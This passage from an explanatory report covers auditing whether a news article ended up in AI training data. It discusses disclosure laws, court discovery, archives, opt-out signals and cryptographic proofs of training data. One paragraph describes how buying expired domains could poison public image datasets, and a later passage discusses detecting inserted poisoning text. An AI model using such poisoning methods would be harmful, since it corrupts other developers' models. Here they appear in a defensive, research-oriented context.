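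That is roughly what the leading companies published. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data for all its systems together as publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given details about particular datasets. The ferry newspaper would learn more from OpenAI's EU summary, which at least names Common Crawl and GPTBot.

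A company that discloses too little about its training data faces an uncertain penalty. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law sets no fines and names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably enforce it under its general law against unfair business practices.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the law requires factual information about a product and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

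On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. Even if California wins, the ferry newspaper would get only another high-level summary.

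### Proposals that would cover individual works

Some US legislators have proposed giving copyright owners information about their own works. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let copyright owners sue a developer that didn't give them the required list or notice, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel that California shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Gray pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with news organizations.

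U.S. Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would let copyright owners get a subpoena from a federal court clerk, without filing a lawsuit, if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identified them with certainty. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

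A law like this would help the ferry newspaper much more than a public summary would. But the newspaper would probably need to supply the article's exact wording, perhaps from an archived copy, because deduplication may have left the text under another site's address.

### What courts have opened up

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, which can include training data in copyright cases against AI companies. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and the New York Daily News search its data on two virtual machines, simulated computers running on a company's servers.

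In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said that on November 14 OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of this material, but without its folder structure and original file names. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI responded that the newspapers had requested the settings change that caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

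The dispute was about the newspapers' search results, although some people thought OpenAI had destroyed its training data. The lawyers could repeat the work, but this would take more time. A file that contains a Times article shows that OpenAI had the article, while the file's name and folder may show which dataset it belonged to and which model OpenAI trained on that dataset. The lawyers said that without the missing names and folders, they couldn't use the recovered results to work out where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles.

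The public has seen very little of what the searches found. Courts issue protective orders that typically limit confidential evidence to the judge, the outside lawyers and approved experts. Even the Times's editors might not be allowed to see it. In a separate California case brought by a group of authors, the two sides agreed to stricter conditions for inspecting OpenAI's data. Reviewers had to read it at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a computer with no internet connection, and could take notes but not copy the data.

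Evidence of this kind becomes public only if someone files it unsealed, a judge describes it in a ruling, or a lawyer presents it in open court. There doesn't seem to be a public list of the articles the newspapers' experts found. The ferry newspaper therefore couldn't use the Times's searches to check for its own article, even though both newspapers' articles might be in the same files.

In November 2025, the court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These could show ChatGPT reproducing news articles, but they don't record what text OpenAI trained it on.

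*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, produced a public list. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. The settlement's website lets anyone search the list by title, so that authors and publishers can check whether they can claim a share.

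The list names books that Anthropic downloaded from either of two pirate libraries, but doesn't establish that Anthropic trained any particular Claude model on them. It covers only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration, so a book's absence doesn't show that Anthropic never had it. The list contains no web pages.

The settlement ended the case before a trial could make more of the evidence public. It also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it downloaded, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them. Authors had good reason to ask for this, but it means later researchers won't be able to compare the list with the files.

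Before the ferry newspaper could sue, it would have to register its copyright, as US law generally requires of American owners. Registration needn't be very expensive, because news websites have been able to register their updates in groups since 2024. But paying lawyers and technical experts to search a training corpus would cost far more than one article is worth, so a small newspaper would realistically need to join with others.

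### Why developers keep training data secret

xAI has made the most detailed public argument that the list of sources is itself a trade secret. It told the court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what to collect.

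A few weeks before the lawsuit, Open Future had argued that all the major developers train on nearly the same material: whatever they can get from the public web. If so, their domain lists would be almost identical and would reveal nothing valuable. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects more fundamentally that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works obtained from other people.

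Open Future is probably right about the largest public sites, but developers also compete on what they filter out and how they weight the rest. The Olmo 3 team kept about one in eighty of the documents it started with, and a rival would learn a lot from a closed developer's equivalent choices. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish these details. The Commission deliberately left out the exact mix of sources, so the trade-secret argument is much weaker against the EU's domain list than against releasing the corpus.

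Security is another possible reason. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could buy expired domains whose pages were listed in public image datasets and replace the pictures that developers would download. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. A list of the sites a developer crawls could help someone plan a similar attack on its next model. But attackers can already choose domains from Common Crawl's public index, so keeping the list secret would give only limited protection. The case for withholding the text itself is stronger, because it may contain personal information. Even so, restricted court inspections show that selected people can search the text without a public release.

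Developers also have an interest in not helping people sue them. US law usually allows at least $750 in damages for each registered work that someone infringes, even if the owner can't prove a loss. A developer that admitted using 100,000 separately registered articles could face a claim of $75 million. Even a developer that believes its training was lawful might not want to defend that position against every newspaper on the list. But EU lawmakers wanted the summaries partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason for an exemption there.

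A developer could avoid most of the trade-secret and security problems by searching for the ferry article and telling only the newspaper what it found. But the newspaper might then sue, so a developer worried about liability would have little reason to offer the search unless a law required it.

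## What records would keep removed pages auditable?

The archive may have hidden the only dated copy of the ferry article, and the AI company doesn't let outsiders search its training text. Either obstacle can stop an editor from tracing the article. Overcoming each one takes a different kind of record, and few of these records exist yet.

| Measure | What an auditor could learn | Status in December 2026 |
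|---|---|---|
| Notice for each removed capture | That the page existed on a certain date, and its digest | Proposed |
| Legal deposit in national libraries | The page's wording on a certain date | In use in many countries |
| Archiving without public display | The same, if the archive or a court grants access | The Guardian's arrangement comes close |
| Training opt-out in robots.txt | Whether the site objected to training at the time | Draft, with support promised by four companies |
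| Committed list of training documents | Whether the developer declared the page | Proposed, using well-established mathematics |
| Proof of training data | Whether the declared documents produced the model | Research prototypes |
| Internal audit trail | What the developer filtered, trained on and released | Proposed, with prototype software |

### A notice in place of the capture

When the Wayback Machine excludes a page, visitors see only a sentence saying it has been excluded. A fuller notice could give the page's address, the date and digest of each hidden capture, the date of and reason for the removal, and whether the archive still has the copy. This would take little new work, because the capture index already stores addresses, dates and digests. Common Crawl could also mark an entry as withheld instead of returning "no captures".

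For the ferry article, the notice might list a capture from March 4, 2024, hidden in July 2025 at the owner's request and still in storage. The editor would then know it was worth asking the archive or a court to reopen the capture. Anyone who found a copy of the original file elsewhere could check it against the digest, though the notice itself wouldn't restore the wording. If a Common Crawl record from the same week had the same digest, and both archives computed digests the same way, the two crawlers almost certainly received identical files. The auditor could then read the article in Common Crawl's WARC file. A mismatch would be only weak evidence that the article itself differed, since a new advertisement in the page's code also changes the digest.

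The nearest existing model is Lumen, a public database of takedown requests formerly called Chilling Effects. The Oakland Archive Policy recommended that archives publish copyright claims there. Google and some other companies send Lumen copies of requests they receive, so researchers can often see who wanted a page removed and why. But companies take part voluntarily, and a takedown request doesn't normally include a capture date or a digest.

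A public list of removals could expose what people wanted forgotten. A news article's address often contains its headline, which may include someone's name and an accusation. Lumen deals with a similar problem by hiding full addresses from casual visitors and providing them on request. The Wayback Machine could show its notice only to people who enter the exact address, so that nobody could browse the removals. That would suit an editor who knows the ferry article's address, but not a researcher who wants to count the pages a newspaper has hidden.

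The digest creates a less obvious privacy problem, because people can use it to test guesses. If someone had all the code of a withdrawn résumé except the last seven digits of a phone number, an ordinary computer could try all ten million possibilities in minutes and find the one that produces the published digest.

An archive can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a nonce, to the page before computing the digest, and keeping the number secret. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, uses a nonce for this purpose. But outsiders then can't compare copies unless the archive gives them the number. Plain digests seem reasonable for news articles and company pages, and secret nonces for pages removed to protect someone's privacy. A nonce doesn't protect a page if someone has already saved its plain digest from an older copy of the index.

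### Copies that libraries keep offline

A notice can't help if the archive never captured the page or has destroyed it. In many countries, the national library may have a copy, because legal deposit laws that once required publishers to hand over printed books now cover websites too. Denmark's law has covered websites since 2005 and France's since 2006. Sweden's national library resumed its daily collection of newspaper websites in late 2018 and expanded it to all Swedish newspapers.

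A library copy preserves a page's wording and provides an independent date. It doesn't show that an AI company's crawler collected the page, and the library may have missed an edit made between two visits. But a deposit law gives the library a legal basis for keeping copies, so the library depends less on a publisher's goodwill than the Internet Archive does.

These collections are hard to access. Readers have to visit a library in France to see the French collection, and the German National Library's reading rooms to see the German one. Denmark gives access only to researchers at Danish research institutions who have special permission. The ferry newspaper's editor would need a researcher's help, and someone who wanted to run a statistical test on thousands of articles might not be allowed to copy the text. Libraries could reduce this problem by running searches for outsiders and certifying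 the results, which would reveal much less text than opening the collection.

The United States has no law that requires a national library to collect every news site. This is a serious gap because most of the news sites known to be limiting the Internet Archive are American. The archive would have to make its own arrangements with those publishers.

The Guardian's arrangement comes closest to preserving pages without displaying them publicly. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the newspaper doesn't block the archive's crawler but hides its archived articles from the public. The archive can therefore collect new articles, but this doesn't show how many it has collected or how long it will keep them.

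The archive could also embargo articles, capturing each one immediately but showing it only after an agreed period. No publisher seems to have announced such an agreement in 2026. A year's delay might protect subscriptions, since few people pay for old news. But AI companies also want old articles, so publishers that sell licenses might insist on a much longer delay. During the embargo, the archive could publish each article's date and digest. An editor could then prove that their own copy matched the hidden one without the archive showing anyone the text.

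### Refusing AI training without refusing archives

*Wayback Machine Director* reports that Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls it "collateral damage" in the conflict between AI companies and publishers. Newspapers might be more willing to allow the archive's crawler if they could refuse AI training separately from other uses.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has had a working group on this since early 2025. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Cloudflare and Common Crawl have sent people to its meetings, according to IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop*. The group has adopted two drafts, neither of which is a finished standard. One defines terms such as "AI training", and the other explains how a site can use them in robots.txt.

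On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A robots.txt rule normally begins with the name of a crawler. The proposal would let sites put a term for a purpose there instead, so a few lines could refuse AI training by every company that recognizes the term. The file format would stay the same, so existing crawlers should be able to read the rule easily.

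The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) notes that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all promised to support it by 2027, which could make it the usual method whatever the IETF decides. Cooper adds that it has no equivalent setting for search, and that the working group is still arguing about how to define AI uses that happen after training. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes its support as voluntary and says the new signal won't replace its existing controls.

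A rule about training would make it clearer to an auditor what the newspaper permitted. It would cover text that OpenAI gets from Common Crawl, which a rule for GPTBot alone may not. The robots.txt files stored with each crawl would show when the newspaper adopted the rule, but not whether OpenAI complied. The rule could also get lost when a crawler takes the article from the Wayback Machine, unless the archive attached the rule to the capture.

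Brewster Kahle, the Internet Archive's founder, opposes adding AI terms to the standard because he expects legislators to turn them into law. Kahle (2025), in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, argues that robots.txt files often don't reflect what a site's owner wants. His example is a rule that closed public domain material on the Library of Congress's website to crawlers. The rule wasn't library policy, but even a deputy librarian couldn't get it removed. He adds that on large platforms the company writes the file, although users write the pages.

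EFF (2026) similarly warns that the preferences could become legally binding in some jurisdictions and give site owners a veto over archiving and research. The EU is already partway there, since companies that sign its code of practice for AI models commit to following machine-readable preferences.

Kahle's example is a good reason for auditors to treat an old robots.txt file as evidence of what the site told crawlers to do, not necessarily of what its owner wanted. It is less persuasive against a rule that mentions AI training, because such a rule is unlikely to be left over from a forgotten technical problem. A purely voluntary rule could also hurt archives, since publishers that don't trust AI companies to follow it will probably keep blocking every crawler they can, including the Internet Archive's. A law that covered only training and exempted preservation and research would avoid most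 of what Kahle and EFF fear, but neither could be confident of getting one that narrow.

### Committing to a list of documents

Better archives can't show what a developer did with a page. To provide that evidence, the developer could use hashes to commit to a list of its training documents without publishing them. Hashes are fingerprints, like the digests in a capture index. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

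A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many documents into one. With four documents, A to D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document to get a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a and b and hashes the result to get e. It does the same with c and d to get f.
3. It joins e and f and hashes the result. This last hash is the root, which the developer publishes.

Suppose document C is the ferry article. To prove it is on the list, the developer gives the editor d and e. The editor hashes their own copy of the article to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, the article was on the list when the developer published the root. The developer can't add or remove a document afterward without changing the root.

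Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof. For about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) documents, the developer has to supply 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A proof for one of the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final training mix would need 32 hashes. The date of the root also matters, because a developer could otherwise draw up a convenient list after a newspaper complained. If the developer posted the root when it released the model, a capture in the Wayback Machine would give it an independent date.

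However, the match has to be exact. If the developer's software dropped a comma from the ferry article, the editor's copy would produce a completely different hash. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap between texts "a fuzzy concept", which makes even a yes-or-no question about one document harder to answer than it sounds.

Hashing every sentence separately would help. With 100 sentences per document, the list of 2³⁰ documents would become about 107 billion entries, but a proof would need only 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes. Short sentences are easy to guess, though, so anyone with the list of hashes could test for private information. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a secret nonce to each sentence, and the editor would then need the developer's help with every search.

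A developer can also claim that an article isn't on the list. To prove this, it could sort the hashes in numerical order before building the tree, then show the two neighboring hashes that the ferry article's hash would fall between. This works only if someone trustworthy has checked that the whole list is in order. Even then, it proves only that the developer didn't declare that exact text. The developer might have trained on other documents that it left off the list, or might never have used the list for this model.

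No leading closed developer seems to publish such a root. Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires developers to let people check whether a particular document was in the training data. They also note that checking a developer's answers requires access to the data. A published root would partly solve this, because the developer couldn't change its list depending on who asked.

### Proving that the list produced the model

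Showing that the model was trained on the data in the list is much harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof of training data" and proposes a set of checks. The developer gives a trusted inspector the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the checkpoints.

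Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues looked for signs of cheating that take less computation to check. They found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but that the effect fades. An inspector can therefore check whether the text each checkpoint predicts unusually well is the text that the developer says came immediately before it. The developer must also derive the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document would scramble the order.

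They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The method exposed false histories that joined two training runs or skipped part of the declared data. The checks used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any repeated stretches of training. But they could miss a modest amount of undeclared text added in a few places, and would very likely miss one hidden ferry article. The researchers said the method couldn't yet detect copyright violations.

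The newest system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), is designed to detect additions as well. A program records every update to the model during training. Each record contains a hash of the text used and fingerprints of the model before and after. The program signs the records, links them in a chain, and repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared text produced the recorded change.

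Liu and Sharma tested this on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their largest test, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. With 1% of updates checked, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted text when there was enough of it to poison a model (deliberately corrupt its behavior).

A 1% random check would still probably miss a single article. If a developer added undeclared text to only one update, the check would have a 1% chance of examining it. The chance of examining at least one such update would rise to 63% if there were 100 of them, and to over 99% if there were 500. The method is therefore better suited to catching a developer that secretly used a newspaper's whole archive than one that used only the ferry article.

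The system also assumes that the developer can't forge or tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers in deliberately obscured code. That is a strong assumption about a company that has skilled engineers and is worried about a lawsuit. The inspector also needs the finished model's files to match them with the records. Outsiders couldn't confirm that the certified model was the one answering them if they could use the chatbot only through a website.

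Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of this need for trust. They let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning on a dataset that the developer has already committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another design, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and model and auditors can ask questions about them later.

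Computing time is the main obstacle. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for base training, proving a one-month run on the same hardware would take about 83 years.

A more limited proof may be useful sooner. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which the developer commits to a finished model and proves how well it performs on text that an auditor chooses. Proving the operations that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 512-token passage and a model with 13 billion parameters. An editor could use a similar system to get a trustworthy loss for the ferry article from a closed model, but would still need matched unused articles for comparison.

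### Records inside the company

A court or regulator that can inspect a developer's files may not need such elaborate mathematics if the developer has kept good records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a dated log in which any later change would be detectable. For base training, it would record where each part of the corpus came from, the license terms, the filtering and deduplication rules, and which version of the data went into which training run. It would also record who approved each decision and which version of the model the company released. Ojewale and colleagues have published open-source software that adds such a log to common development tools.

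This would help connect the corpus to the chatbot people use, a link that the other measures mostly leave people to take on trust. But records about whole parts of a corpus wouldn't show whether the ferry article survived filtering. The developer would also need to keep an entry for each page, with its address, crawl date and digest, and the step at which the software retained or discarded it.

A company that can afford to train a large model can afford to store these records, including addresses and dates. Without those, a 32-byte hash and a one-byte outcome code for each of the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team started with would take about 8.3 terabytes, a small fraction of the space that a single Common Crawl release occupies.

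A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent a developer from making a false entry or omitting a dataset. An inspector would have to compare a sample of the entries with the stored pages and the code that ran. Outsiders would still need someone with access to search the log for them, and Ojewale and colleagues' proposal doesn't require any company to allow such searches.
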